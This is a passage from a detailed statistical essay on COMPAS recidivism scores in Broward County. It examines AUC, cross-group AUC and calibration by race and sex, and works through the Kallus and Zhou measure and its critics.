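Women and men have nearly identical ROC curves and similar error rates at ProPublica's cut-off. Black and white defendants also have similar curves, but their error rates at that cut-off differ widely.

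Downey takes the similar curves and AUCs as a sign that COMPAS could be calibrated equally for women and men, but calibration doesn't require similar AUCs. An agency could report women's own reoffending rate at each score even if the scores ranked women badly. The similar AUCs mean that women's corrected scores would separate recidivists from non-recidivists about as well as men's.

### What AUC leaves out

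Some researchers think AUC has too much influence over which risk tools governments adopt. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, argue in *The Misuse of AUC* that agencies treat it as proof that a tool is accurate overall, although it measures only ranking. They point out that arguments about the accuracy of COMPAS in the *Loomis* case also relied on AUC.

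In one of their examples, the tool with the higher AUC makes fewer correct predictions. Two tools each rank ten people, five of whom reoffend, and each predicts that its top five will reoffend. The first has an AUC of 0.84 but gets only six people right, because it puts two recidivists just below the cut-off and two non-recidivists just above it. The second puts one recidivist at the very bottom and one non-recidivist at the very top. It gets the other eight people right, but its AUC is only 0.64 because those two errors put nine of the 25 pairs of a recidivist and a non-recidivist in the wrong order.

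Choosing a tool by its AUC can also hide a policy decision. The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which AUC does not take into account. AUC also includes cut-offs that no court would use, such as one that would detain nearly everybody.

A tool with a good AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it scores as High, because the share who reoffend also depends on the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives approximate predictive values for a tool with an AUC of 0.70. About 70% of the people it flags will reoffend if the base rate is 50%, but only about 25% if the base rate is 10%, and 10% if it is 3%. COMPAS shows the same effect. In the figures from Flores and colleagues, both scales have an AUC of 0.71, but 75% of people labeled High on the general scale had a new arrest and 45% of those labeled High on the violent scale had a new violent arrest.

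Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, replied that most of these objections apply to any measure used on its own. They also objected to judging AUC by whether it agrees with accuracy, since accuracy can be a worse guide when an outcome is rare. The Broward data support this point. Among the 6,454 defendants in ProPublica's table for the violent scale, COMPAS made the right prediction for 70%. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have been right for 89%, although it would give a judge no information and have an AUC of 0.5.

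Baker and colleagues find it useful that AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, because this lets researchers compare a tool's performance in different places. They suggest calculating the area under only part of the curve when some cut-offs are unrealistic, and always reporting other measures as well. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues disagree with them less than the two papers' titles suggest. They don't rule out AUC, and say that practitioners should choose measures to suit the decision.

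### Why equal AUCs don't show equal treatment

The reply from Baker and colleagues doesn't justify inferring that a tool is fair because its AUC is equal across groups. The US Department of Justice made that inference about PATTERN, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending among federal prisoners and affects whether they can earn earlier release. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues quote a 2020 report in which the department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. The department later changed the cut-offs between risk categories, partly to reduce racial and ethnic disparities. Moving a cut-off doesn't change the AUC of the underlying scores, so the department could not have detected those disparities by comparing AUCs.

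A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two groups of four people start with the same scores. In each group, the two people who go on to reoffend have an 8 and a 4, and the other two have a 6 and a 3. Someone then adds two points to every score in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of people who reoffend | 8 and 4 | 10 and 6 |
| Scores of people who do not | 6 and 3 | 8 and 5 |
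| Within-group AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate, counting 5 and above | 50% | 100% |
| False negative rate, counting 5 and above | 50% | 0% |

Each group has four possible pairs of one recidivist and one non-recidivist. In group A, the recidivist with a score of 8 ranks above both non-recidivists, who have scores of 6 and 3, while the recidivist with a score of 4 ranks above only the second. Three of the four pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUC of 0.75. Adding two points to both scores in a pair doesn't change their order, so the AUC in group B is also 0.75. But if a court detains everyone with a score of 5 or above, it will hold two people from group A and all four from group B.

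The groups have the same base rate, so a difference in reoffending can't explain the gap. The scores also mean different things in the two groups. The person with an 8 reoffends only in group A, and the person with a 6 reoffends only in group B. On the real COMPAS scale, a two-point increase would change the AUC slightly, because scores stop at 10 and some people at the top would become tied.

The results for women are a milder version of this example. Downey found that women score one to two points higher than men with the same recorded risk, yet the within-group AUCs are similar, at 0.693 and 0.708. Northpointe's evidence of accuracy equity has the same limitation. If COMPAS had added a point for every Black defendant who scored below 10, the AUC for Black defendants would have changed only slightly, because of new ties at 10. The evidence against such a shift has to come from elsewhere,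 such as the similar reoffending rates of Black and white defendants with the same score.

Within-group AUCs can't detect such a shift because they never compare people from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a cross-group AUC, which compares recidivists in one group with non-recidivists in another.

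## Ranking accuracy between groups

The cross-group AUC is the chance that a random recidivist from one group scores higher than a random non-recidivist from another, with ties counted as half. Two groups have two cross-group AUCs, because the recidivist can come from either group. The cross-group gap is the difference between them. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* calls the cross-group AUC the xAUC and the gap the xAUC disparity.

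In the invented example of eight people, group B's scores were group A's plus two points. The measure detects this shift, but the within-group AUCs do not, because they were 0.75 for both groups.

B's recidivists scored 10 and 6, and A's non-recidivists scored 6 and 3. The recidivist with a 10 outranks both non-recidivists, and the one with a 6 outranks one and ties with the other. That makes 3.5 successes in four pairs, an AUC of 0.875. In the reverse comparison, A's recidivists scored 8 and 4, and B's non-recidivists scored 8 and 5. The recidivist with an 8 wins one pair and ties the other, and the one with a 4 loses both, which gives an AUC of 0.375. The gap is 0.5. Without the extra two points, all four AUCs would be 0.75 and there would be no gap.

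### The cross-group curve

The cross-group curve is a ROC curve whose two rates come from different groups. For each cut-off, it plots the share of group A's recidivists who score above the cut-off (vertical axis) against the share of group B's non-recidivists who do (horizontal axis). The area under this curve is the cross-group AUC, just as the area under an ordinary ROC curve is the ordinary AUC.

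Each point on the curve applies the same cut-off to both groups. Kallus and Zhou note that this suits settings where the law restricts treating groups differently.

A perfect score has a cross-group AUC of 1 in both directions, and a score no better than chance has 0.5 in both, so neither produces a gap. Gaps can arise between these extremes, where nearly all real risk tools fall.

### Black and white defendants in Broward

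Flores and colleagues' counts for the Low, Medium and High labels are enough for a first calculation. COMPAS labeled 5% of white non-recidivists and 38% of Black recidivists High, and it labeled 22% and 72% of them, respectively, Medium or High. The cross-group curve for these two groups therefore runs from (0%, 0%) through (5%, 38%) and (22%, 72%) to (100%, 100%).

Straight lines between these points divide the area into three pieces. The middle piece is 17 percentage points wide, because 17% of white non-recidivists were labeled Medium. Its height rises from 38% to 72%, an average of 55%. That average is also the chance that a random Black recidivist outranks a white non-recidivist labeled Medium. The other pieces work the same way:

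| Label of the non-recidivist | Share of white non-recidivists | Chance that a Black recidivist outranks them | Share of Black non-recidivists | Chance that a white recidivist outranks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Medium | 17% | 55% | 28% | 35% |
| Low | 78% | 86% | 58% | 75% |

Multiplying each share by the chance next to it and adding up the rows gives the two cross-group AUCs:

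*Black recidivist over white non-recidivist: 0.05 × 0.19 + 0.17 × 0.55 + 0.78 × 0.86 = 0.77*

*White recidivist over Black non-recidivist: 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.35 + 0.58 × 0.75 = 0.55*

The labels are a coarse version of the scores. Northpointe's July 2016 reply to ProPublica has an appendix with the true and false positive rates for each race at every cut-off on the ten-point scale. Pairing one race's true positive rates with the other's false positive rates, and adding up the pieces as before, gives these results for the general recidivism scale:

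| | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black recidivist over Black non-recidivist | 0.69 |
| White recidivist over white non-recidivist | 0.69 |
| Black recidivist over white non-recidivist | about 0.82 |
| White recidivist over Black non-recidivist | about 0.55 |

The gap is about 0.27. With samples of this size its standard error is roughly 0.015, so the gap is far too large to be chance. The two cross-group figures are calculated from rounded published rates, and Northpointe did not report them, so the second decimal place is uncertain.

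COMPAS ranks people equally well within each race, but it is barely better than chance at ranking white recidivists above Black non-recidivists. Northpointe's claim of "accuracy equity" therefore holds only for comparisons within a race.

A simple model shows how both can hold. Kallus and Zhou work out the cross-group AUC for scores that follow a bell curve within each group and outcome. If all the curves have the same spread, only the distances between their averages matter. Let *s* be the distance between recidivists and non-recidivists of the same race, and *h* the distance between Black and white defendants with the same outcome, both in standard deviations. Then:

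*within-group AUC = Φ(s / √2)*

*Black recidivist over white non-recidivist = Φ((s + h) / √2)*

*White recidivist over Black non-recidivist = Φ((s − h) / √2)*

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. A within-group AUC of 0.69 corresponds to an *s* of 0.70. With *h* set to 0.56, the cross-group AUCs are 0.81 and 0.54, close to the Broward figures. Black defendants' scores were thus, on average, a little over half a standard deviation higher than those of white defendants with the same outcome. This gap was nearly as large as the one between recidivists and non-recidivists of the same race, so white recidivists and Black non-recidivists had similar scores.

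In this model, the gap disappears only if *h* is zero, which would also equalise the error rates at every cut-off. The cross-group gap therefore belongs with ProPublica's error rates in the separation family of measures, although it needs no cut-off. The match isn't exact when the spreads differ. Kallus and Zhou show that unequal spreads can create a gap between groups with the same average scores. Two groups can also have unequal error rates whose effects on the gap cancel out.

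### How the overall AUC combines the four figures

Someone who calculates a single AUC for all defendants is averaging the four figures above. Each gets a weight equal to its share of all possible pairs of a recidivist and a non-recidivist:

*overall AUC = sum over groups a and b of (a's share of recidivists) × (b's share of non-recidivists) × (AUC for a's recidivists over b's non-recidivists)*

In ProPublica's larger sample, Black defendants were 66% of the Black and white recidivists and 55% of the non-recidivists. That makes the weights 0.36 for pairs of two Black defendants, 0.30 for a Black recidivist and a white non-recidivist, 0.18 for a white recidivist and a Black non-recidivist, and 0.15 for two white defendants:

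*0.36 × 0.69 + 0.30 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.69 ≈ 0.70*

This is close to the AUC of 0.71 for the full scores in Flores and colleagues' sample. It is slightly higher than either within-group AUC because the easy cross-group pairs outnumber the hard ones. A developer who judges a tool by its overall AUC may therefore have no reason to notice the gap, and could benefit from it.

Partial averages, which Kallus and Zhou call balanced variants, show which group is affected. One compares each group's recidivists with all non-recidivists, and the other compares all recidivists with each group's non-recidivists. The Broward figures imply that a Black recidivist outranks a random non-recidivist of either race about 75% of the time, and a white recidivist does so about 61% of the time. A random recidivist outranks a white non-recidivist about 78% of the time and a Black non-recidivist about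 64% of the time. Both differences are about 0.14, so COMPAS ranks white recidivists below Black recidivists by about as much as it ranks Black non-recidivists above white non-recidivists.

Other researchers arrived at similar comparisons. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) groups equal within-group AUCs, equal cross-group AUCs and one of the balanced conditions into a single family of constraints. It attributes the balanced condition to separate 2019 work by Borkan and colleagues.

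### What Kallus and Zhou tested

Kallus and Zhou's published results for Broward are close to the hand calculation, but they are not results for COMPAS. The two researchers, from Cornell University, trained their own logistic regression on the defendants' records and tested how well it ranked people it had not seen. They wrote that they avoided the decile scores in order to do a more fine-grained analysis. (Becker and colleagues later calculated the gap from the decile scores themselves.)

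They used ProPublica's data on 6,167 people and repeated the evaluation on 50 random splits, each with 70% for training and 30% for testing. The model had 402 input columns, including age and prior arrests. Most of the columns probably just marked which offence a person was charged with, since *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) cut the same file from 403 columns to 14 by removing the charge descriptions.

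Kallus and Zhou code *not* reoffending as the positive outcome, so a high score in their paper is good news for the defendant. Their figure for Black non-recidivists scoring above white recidivists is what the terms used so far would call a white recidivist outranking a Black non-recidivist on risk. Translated in this way, and with standard errors in brackets, the results are:

| | Logistic regression | RankBoost |
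|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC, Black defendants | 0.737 (0.011) | 0.745 (0.011) |
| Within-group AUC, white defendants | 0.701 (0.018) | 0.703 (0.014) |
| Black recidivist over white non-recidivist | 0.813 (0.018) | 0.827 (0.016) |
| White recidivist over Black non-recidivist | 0.604 (0.023) | 0.599 (0.025) |

The logistic regression has a gap of 0.21, even though its within-group AUC is slightly higher for Black defendants. RankBoost, a method that learns to rank positive cases above negative ones, produced a gap of 0.23, so training a model specifically to rank well did not reduce the gap. Neither model uses Northpointe's formula, so a gap of this size evidently doesn't require anything peculiar to COMPAS.

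Kallus and Zhou overstate the result when they describe Black innocents as "nearly indistinguishable from actually guilty whites", because the AUC of 0.604 is well above 0.5. Their description also treats a new charge as guilt and the absence of one as innocence, but the Broward records can't establish either.

#### Which outcome, and which defendants

The paper's description of its outcome is inconsistent. It defines the positive outcome as non-recidivism within two years and the negative one as *violent* recidivism, so people with a new non-violent charge fit neither definition. A caption also refers to violent recidivism prediction. The final conference version has the same wording.

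Kallus and Zhou's results suggest that their outcome was general recidivism, not violent recidivism. They report a Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, of about 0.21 for both races. Only about 11% of defendants in ProPublica's violent data had a new violent charge, so giving everybody an 11% risk would produce a Brier score of about 0.10, and a trained model is unlikely to do twice as badly. For general recidivism, giving everybody the base rate of 45% would produce a score of about 0.25, and 0.21 is a plausible improvement on that. *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* also lists a file of exactly 6,167 people with rearrest within two years as its outcome.

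The paper doesn't mention a second oddity. Kallus and Zhou's sample has 6,167 people, almost as many as ProPublica's smaller sample of 6,172, but 894 of those 6,172 people are neither Black nor white. Kallus and Zhou must have included most of the 894 to reach 6,167, even though the prepared file had only two categories for race.

The group called Black in this comparison almost certainly includes everyone who isn't white, including Hispanic defendants, whose scores were lower on average. The balanced variants are weighted averages of the four AUCs in the table, so the weights can be calculated from them. The group must make up about 71% of recidivists and 62% of non-recidivists, which are the shares of everyone who isn't white in ProPublica's smaller sample. In a sample limited to Black and white defendants, Black defendants would make up 67% and 54%. The broader group may be one reason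 the gap is smaller than the 0.27 calculated from Northpointe's rates, though the two scores also differ in other ways.

#### Who bears the errors

In Kallus and Zhou's results, the balanced comparison differs by 0.125 between the two groups' recidivists and by 0.083 between their non-recidivists. They conclude that the disparity comes mainly from scoring risky white defendants too low. The evidence for this is thin, because the two differences are only 0.04 apart and each of the four AUCs behind them has a standard error of between 0.012 and 0.019. In the hand calculation for the actual COMPAS scores, the two differences are almost equal.

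Kallus and Zhou also break the average down by person. For each Black non-recidivist, they calculate the share of white recidivists the model ranks as riskier. The mean of these shares is the cross-group AUC, and their spread shows whether everyone faces a moderate chance of being misranked or a few people face a very high one. In the earlier table of COMPAS labels, for example, a white recidivist outranks a Black non-recidivist 55% of the time on average, but the rate is 75% when the non-recidivist is labeled Low and only 10% when labeled High.

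In their model, the spread was wide when comparing Black non-recidivists with white recidivists. The model rated 15 white recidivists safer than nearly all the Black non-recidivists. A developer could look up those 15 records and ask what information the model lacked. This is a more practical use of the measure than reporting a single gap.

#### Other data

The same pattern appears outside criminal justice. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data from 4,658 people in the Framingham heart study to predict coronary heart disease within ten years. The within-group AUC was 0.768 for both women and men. But the model ranked a man who developed the disease above a woman who didn't 79.5% of the time, and a woman who developed it above a man who didn't only 73.7% of the time. If doctors used the ranking to offer preventive care, women who needed it would be more likely than men to go without it.

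In census data on income, the model ranked high-earning white people above low-earning Black people 94% of the time, but high-earning Black people above low-earning white people only 87% of the time. A lender who relied on such a score could deny credit to Black applicants who earned enough to repay it.

### More than two groups

For *k* groups there are *k*² AUCs, *k* within-group and the rest cross-group. ProPublica's data has six racial categories, so it gives 36 AUCs. Splitting each category by sex would give 144, many of them based on a handful of people.

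In August 2026, Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed a shorter list, with one number per group, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. Their group-level AUC takes every pair of a positive and a negative case that includes at least one member of the group, and measures the share ranked correctly.

They tested it on PREVENT, an equation for predicting cardiovascular disease, using the records of 166,088 patients. The within-group AUC was 0.781 for Hispanic patients and 0.777 for others, but the group-level AUC was 0.710 for Hispanic patients and 0.785 for others. The equation ranked Hispanic patients less accurately against the whole population than against one another. The results for patients with public insurance are harder to interpret because their AUC was higher at group level than within the group (0.825 versus 0.676), while a version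 of the AUC that accounts for the timing of disease was lower (0.630 versus 0.683).

The simplification can hide large disparities because a pair counts for a group whether its member is the positive or the negative case, which averages the two directions together. In the Broward data, the group-level AUC is about 0.71 for both Black and white defendants, so the 0.27 gap disappears. With only two groups, both numbers include all the cross-group pairs, and the pairs that are easy to rank offset those that are hard to rank. Wang and colleagues warn that their measure should not be used alone or replace more detailed subgroup analysis, and the COMPAS results support that warning.

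*FairPOT* (2025) loses less information. It measures fairness by the absolute value of the cross-group gap, which shows the size of the disparity but not which group it disadvantages. A score counts as fair if this value is below a chosen tolerance.

### When a ranking matters

Much of the COMPAS dispute concerns a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to hold someone before trial. Kallus and Zhou argue that officials often use risk scores instead to decide how much of something a person gets or who gets it first. Corrections agencies match the intensity of services to a person's risk of reoffending. Hospitals rank patients for scarce treatment, lenders set interest rates by predicted risk of default, and cities decide which pipes or buildings to inspect first. *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020) is a case study of one such use,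 in which predictions of reoffending help direct social services.

Uses like these may have no single cut-off at which to count false positives, but a ranking measure still applies. Suppose a probation office requires one visit a month from people labeled Low, two from those labeled Medium and four from those labeled High. Under the Broward labels, a white recidivist would make fewer visits than a Black non-recidivist in about 25% of pairs, while a Black recidivist would make fewer than a white non-recidivist in only 8%. These percentages would stay the same if the office required three, five and twenty visits, because they depend only on the order. Kallus and Zhou's strongest argument for the measure is that it describes the consequences of any policy that gives more to people with higher scores.

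Whether a gap harms a group depends on what the office uses the score to assign. If it assigns supervision, Black non-recidivists bear an unnecessary burden. If it provides help with housing or addiction, the gap harms white recidivists, who needed the help but were ranked lower than they should have been. Kallus and Zhou therefore reverse their interpretation of the gap when the score is used to direct a benefit.

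The argument works less well when places are scarce. If a treatment programme can take 50 people out of a thousand, only the top of the ranking matters, but AUC counts a mix-up between the 700th and 800th person as much as one at the top. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that other ranking measures focus on the top of a list. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues object that AUC includes cut-offs nobody would use, and this objection applies to cross-group AUC too.

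Ranking measures also suit COMPAS because they don't depend on the size of the steps between deciles. The balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues compare groups' average scores, which are hard to interpret for deciles because the steps are unequal. The cross-group AUC uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale in the same way for everyone doesn't change it.

### Is a gap evidence of a bad score?

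NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, published the paper after its reviewers disagreed about it. One of the three strongly supported it because it clarified the COMPAS debate and extended the established idea of separation to rankings. Another thought it gave no clear reason to prefer the new measure to existing ones. That reviewer mainly objected that the measure could show a large gap for the best possible predictor and no gap for a score that consistently misjudged one group's risk.

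A small example bears this out. In group A, ten people have a 20% risk of reoffending and ten have a 60% risk. In group B, ten have a 40% risk and ten have an 80% risk. Each person's score is their exact risk, and the expected number of people reoffend:

| | Score equals true risk | Every B score lowered by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC, A | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Within-group AUC, B | 0.71 | 0.71 |
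| B recidivist over A non-recidivist | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| A recidivist over B non-recidivist | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0.33 | −0.08 |

The scores in the first column couldn't be improved with the information available, yet the gap is larger than the one for COMPAS. In the second column, the tool understates the risk of everyone in group B, and the gap nearly disappears. An official who wanted correct risk estimates and chose the tool with the smaller gap would choose the wrong one.

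The example also shows a problem with the word "misranking". If a person with a 40% risk reoffends and one with a 60% risk doesn't, the pair counts as misranked, although the score ranked the riskier person higher. The reviewer complained that the term suggests an error to fix, while Kallus and Zhou caution against adjusting scores to close the gap. They defend the measure as a diagnosis. That is reasonable, but the measure is of limited use for this purpose if it can't distinguish a faulty score from an accurate one applied to groups with different risks.

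Kallus and Zhou acknowledge part of this difficulty. Each cross-group AUC compares a random recidivist from one group with a random non-recidivist from the other, regardless of how common such people are in their groups. Anyone who treats a gap between the two AUCs as unfair therefore assumes that a random Black non-recidivist and a random white non-recidivist should face similar risks of misranking, even if the groups reoffend at different rates. Kallus and Zhou call this assumption "equipoise". It resembles the argument for equal error rates, so someone who rejects that argument has little reason to accept equipoise.

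According to the critical reviewer's response, the authors replied that there were "no metrics specifically for disparate impacts of continuous risk probability scores". The reviewer answered that psychologists had long had a test for such scores. Flores and colleagues applied it to COMPAS and found no significant bias on the general scale. The cross-group gap suggested a great deal of bias, and the reviewer asked which result to believe.

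The two results are compatible. Flores and colleagues compared the outcomes of people with the same score, while the cross-group gap compares the scores of people with the same outcome. The first comparison tests what an official can learn about risk from a score, and the second describes how the resulting burdens fall on people who did or did not later face a new charge. The area chair, who summed up the reviews, took a similar view. The chair considered the difficulty with unequal base rates a potential weakness but not a fatal one, because the authors had not claimed that their measure was better than others, only that it showed something otherwise hard to see.

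## What ranking measures show and miss for women and men

COMPAS has a large cross-group gap between Black and white defendants, even though a given score means about the same risk for both. The cross-group gap between women and men is close to zero, but women reoffend less often than men with the same score.

### The cross-group gap by sex

The error tables in Downey's notebook for Elements of Data Science are enough for a first calculation. They have only two levels, above and below the cut-off. A recidivist outranks a non-recidivist if the first is above the cut-off and the second is below it, and they tie if both are on the same side. Write TPR for the true positive rate in the recidivist's group and FPR for the false positive rate in the non-recidivist's group. The chance of outranking is TPR × (1 − FPR), and the chance of a tie is TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). Adding half of the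 second to the first gives:

*cross-group AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2*

In Broward, 62.9% of male recidivists and 60.8% of female recidivists scored above the cut-off, along with 32.4% of male non-recidivists and 32.1% of female ones. The formula gives these results, with race for comparison:

| | Two-level AUC |
|---|---|
| Male recidivist over female non-recidivist | 0.65 |
| Female recidivist over male non-recidivist | 0.64 |
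| Black recidivist over white non-recidivist | 0.74 |
| White recidivist over Black non-recidivist | 0.54 |

The gap is about 0.01 by sex, with a standard error of 0.015, and 0.21 by race. With only two score levels, the gap is the average of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates, so at a single cut-off the measure adds no information beyond ProPublica's error rates. Those differences are 20 and 21 percentage points by race, and 2 points and less than half a point by sex.

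Using all ten scores can change the result, because many people on the same side of the cut-off have different scores. The racial gap grows from 0.21 to 0.27. Calculating the exact gap between women and men would require the number of recidivists and non-recidivists of each sex at every score. *COMPAS Analysis II*, an online notebook, prints the equivalent rates for Black and white defendants. These also give a gap of 0.27, although the notebook includes later charges outside the two-year window. Downey calculated the rates for women and men but published them only as a graph.

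Downey's notebook gives AUCs of 0.708 for men, 0.693 for women and 0.706 for everyone. The overall AUC is a weighted average of the two within-group and two cross-group AUCs, so these values imply that the cross-group AUCs average about 0.70. They do not determine the gap between the two. If the scores follow the bell-curve model from the analysis of race, the error rates at the cut-off suggest cross-group AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.70.

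*Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* gives a similar result for an older sample from the same county, scored in 2009. It doesn't report how many women received each risk label, but the numbers can be worked out from its rearrest rates. Of the 390 people labeled High who had a full year of follow-up, 61.0% had a new arrest. The rate was 51.3% for women and 62.1% for men, so about 39 must have been women. The same reasoning gives about 102 women labeled Medium and 259 labeled Low. The rearrests implied by these numbers add up to the published total of 746.

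With these counts, a male recidivist outranks a female non-recidivist about 70% of the time, and a female recidivist outranks a male non-recidivist about 66% of the time. This gap of 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since only about 69 of the women had a new arrest. Yet men labeled Medium in this sample were more than twice as likely to be arrested again as women with the same label.

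### Why the measure misses the difference in risk

A cross-group AUC compares people whose outcomes are already known, so, like an error rate, it doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. If half of Broward's 498 female recidivists were removed from the data at random, the remaining half would have about the same mix of scores, so all the AUCs and the cross-group gap would stay about the same. But the share of women above the cut-off who reoffended would fall from 51% to 34%, while the share for men would still be 64%. The scores would then overstate women's risk much more than they do now.

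Bayes' rule shows how large the difference in risk must be if women and men with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores:

*odds of reoffending at a given score = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio of that score*

A score's likelihood ratio is the share of recidivists who have that score divided by the share of non-recidivists who have it. If each score's likelihood ratio is the same for both sexes, men's odds of reoffending must be higher than women's by the same factor at all ten scores. That factor is the ratio of their base-rate odds, 0.898 / 0.555, or about 1.62. The actual ratios of men's to women's odds of a new charge are close to this, at 1.66 above the cut-off and 1.54 below it.

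When base rates differ between women and men, equal score distributions of this kind guarantee that the scores do not mean the same for both. An official who sees no gap between the two groups might wrongly assume that the scores are equivalent.

The ratio of base-rate odds between Black and white defendants is 1.059 / 0.649, or 1.63, almost the same as the ratio between men and women. Recorded reoffending therefore differs about as much by gender as by race, but COMPAS scores reflect far more of the racial difference.

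### What equal predictive values would do to the ranking

Downey's cut-offs of 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women would give both sexes the same predictive values. They would put 69.0% of male recidivists and 39.1% of male non-recidivists above the cut-off, compared with 25.8% of female recidivists and 9.1% of female non-recidivists. The two-level formula would then give an AUC of 0.80 for male recidivists over female non-recidivists and 0.43 for female recidivists over male non-recidivists.

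The second figure is below 0.5, so a woman who reoffends would rank below a man who doesn't more often than above him. In 29% of pairs, she would be below the cut-off and he would be above it. The reverse would happen in 16%, and the rest would be ties, with both on the same side of the cut-off.

Equal predictive values would have almost the same effect by race. In *Recidivism*, an earlier notebook on the same data, Downey (2018) used what he called a constant predictive value model, assigning every group the whole sample's predictive values and calculating the error rates that follow from each group's base rate. Under this model, the false positive rate would be 53% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and the cross-group AUCs would be 0.81 and 0.44. The actual false positive rates are 45% and 23%. Downey describes COMPAS as "tempered" because its error rates differ by race,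 but less than this model predicts. For women, the model predicts a false positive rate of 9%, while the actual rate is 32%.

These figures probably exaggerate the conflict, because equal predictive values require setting the groups' cut-offs further apart than their difference in risk justifies. A better comparison is with a score where the same value corresponds to the same risk in each group.

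### How much of the racial gap base rates can explain

Suppose that a score is perfectly calibrated for Black and white defendants, and that the evidence behind it is equally informative about both. A simple model can estimate the gap that their different base rates would produce. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

*log-odds of reoffending = log-odds of the base rate + log likelihood ratio of the evidence*

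Assume that the evidence about each person can be summarised in one number. This number follows a bell curve among recidivists and another bell curve of the same width among non-recidivists, with averages *s* standard deviations apart. If someone is *x* standard deviations above the non-recidivist average, comparing the heights of the two curves at that point gives:

*log likelihood ratio = s × x − s² / 2*

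The average *x* is 0 for non-recidivists and *s* for recidivists. Their log likelihood ratios therefore average −*s*²/2 and +*s*²/2, a difference of *s*², with a standard deviation of *s* in each group.

The base rate then moves everyone in a group up or down by the same amount. Let *D* be the log-odds of the Black base rate minus the log-odds of the white one. On average, a Black recidivist scores *s*² + *D* higher than a white non-recidivist, and a white recidivist scores *s*² − *D* higher than a Black non-recidivist. The difference between two randomly chosen people's scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2, so:

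*Black recidivist over white non-recidivist = Φ((s² + D) / (s√2))*

*White recidivist over Black non-recidivist = Φ((s² − D) / (s√2))*

Φ(*z*) is again the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. A within-group AUC of 0.69 corresponds to an *s* of 0.70, so *s*² is 0.49. The base-rate odds of 1.059 and 0.649 give a *D* of 0.49 as well. The first AUC is therefore Φ(0.99), or 0.84. The two terms in the second AUC happen to cancel, so it is Φ(0), or 0.50.

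The model's gap is 0.34, compared with 0.27 for the actual scores. The model is only an illustration, but it suggests that the recorded difference in base rates is enough to produce the whole racial gap in COMPAS. A perfectly calibrated score with the same accuracy would have had a slightly larger gap.

The bell-curve model also comes close to the results Kallus and Zhou reported for their own logistic regression, which they described as calibrated by group. The regression's within-group AUCs average 0.72, and the base-rate odds in the group they call Black were about 1.5 times those of white defendants. With these inputs, the model gives cross-group AUCs of about 0.82 and 0.60, compared with the reported 0.813 and 0.604. A calibrated score would have a gap of about this size with these base rates, although Kallus and Zhou presented the gap as an inequity in accuracy.

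Better evidence would shrink the gap. If the within-group AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.80 and the base rates stayed the same, the model's cross-group AUCs would be 0.87 and 0.71, and the gap would fall by about half, to 0.16. A tool that used only race, giving every defendant the base rate of their racial group, would be calibrated but would rank every Black defendant above every white defendant. Its cross-group AUCs would be 1 and 0, the largest possible gap.

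### What a calibrated score would do for women and men

For sex, *D* is 0.48. With a within-group AUC of 0.70, a calibrated score would have an AUC of about 0.84 for male recidivists over female non-recidivists and 0.53 for female recidivists over male non-recidivists. The actual scores have estimated AUCs of 0.71 and 0.70. Correcting them for sex would therefore create a cross-group gap of about 0.31, slightly larger than the racial gap in COMPAS under Kallus and Zhou's measure.

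The same model shows how COMPAS divides each difference in base rates between ranking and calibration. Let *h* be how much higher one group scores than the other among people with the same outcome, in standard deviations. Moving *h* along the scale changes the log likelihood ratio by *s* × *h*. The scores therefore reflect *s* × *h* of the difference in log-odds, and the remaining *D* − *s* × *h* is the difference between people with the same score:

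| | Black and white defendants | Men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in base-rate log-odds (*D*) | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Reflected in the scores (*s* × *h*) | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Left between people with the same score | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The difference of 0.10 by race means that the odds of reoffending are about 1.1 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants with the same score. Flores and colleagues estimated 1.09 after also controlling for age and sex. The difference of 0.46 by sex means that the odds are about 1.6 times as high for men as for women with the same score. The figures for sex are less certain because the estimate of *h* comes from a single cut-off.

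Developers can make scores mean the same thing for both sexes, at least in some settings. *Comparing meters to yards* reports that separate methods for girls and boys achieved predictive parity in its study of young offenders in ten states. A shared tool was still likely to place girls in too high a risk category, even when more girls were added to its data or girls and boys were weighted equally. If girls reoffend less often, the bell-curve model implies that the gender-specific methods should have a cross-group gap, although they could rank young people within each sex as accurately as before.

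For COMPAS, such a correction should slightly improve the overall ranking of defendants. Based on the model's cross-group figures and Downey's within-group AUCs, the overall AUC would rise from 0.706 to about 0.711. But individual women would move far down the ranking. The share of pairs in which a female recidivist outranks a male non-recidivist would fall from about 70% to about 53%.

A probation office that used the corrected ranking to decide who must report most often would require fewer unnecessary visits from women who don't reoffend. If it used the same ranking to allocate treatment places, some women who go on to reoffend would lose their places to men who don't reoffend.

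### What the model proves and what it only illustrates

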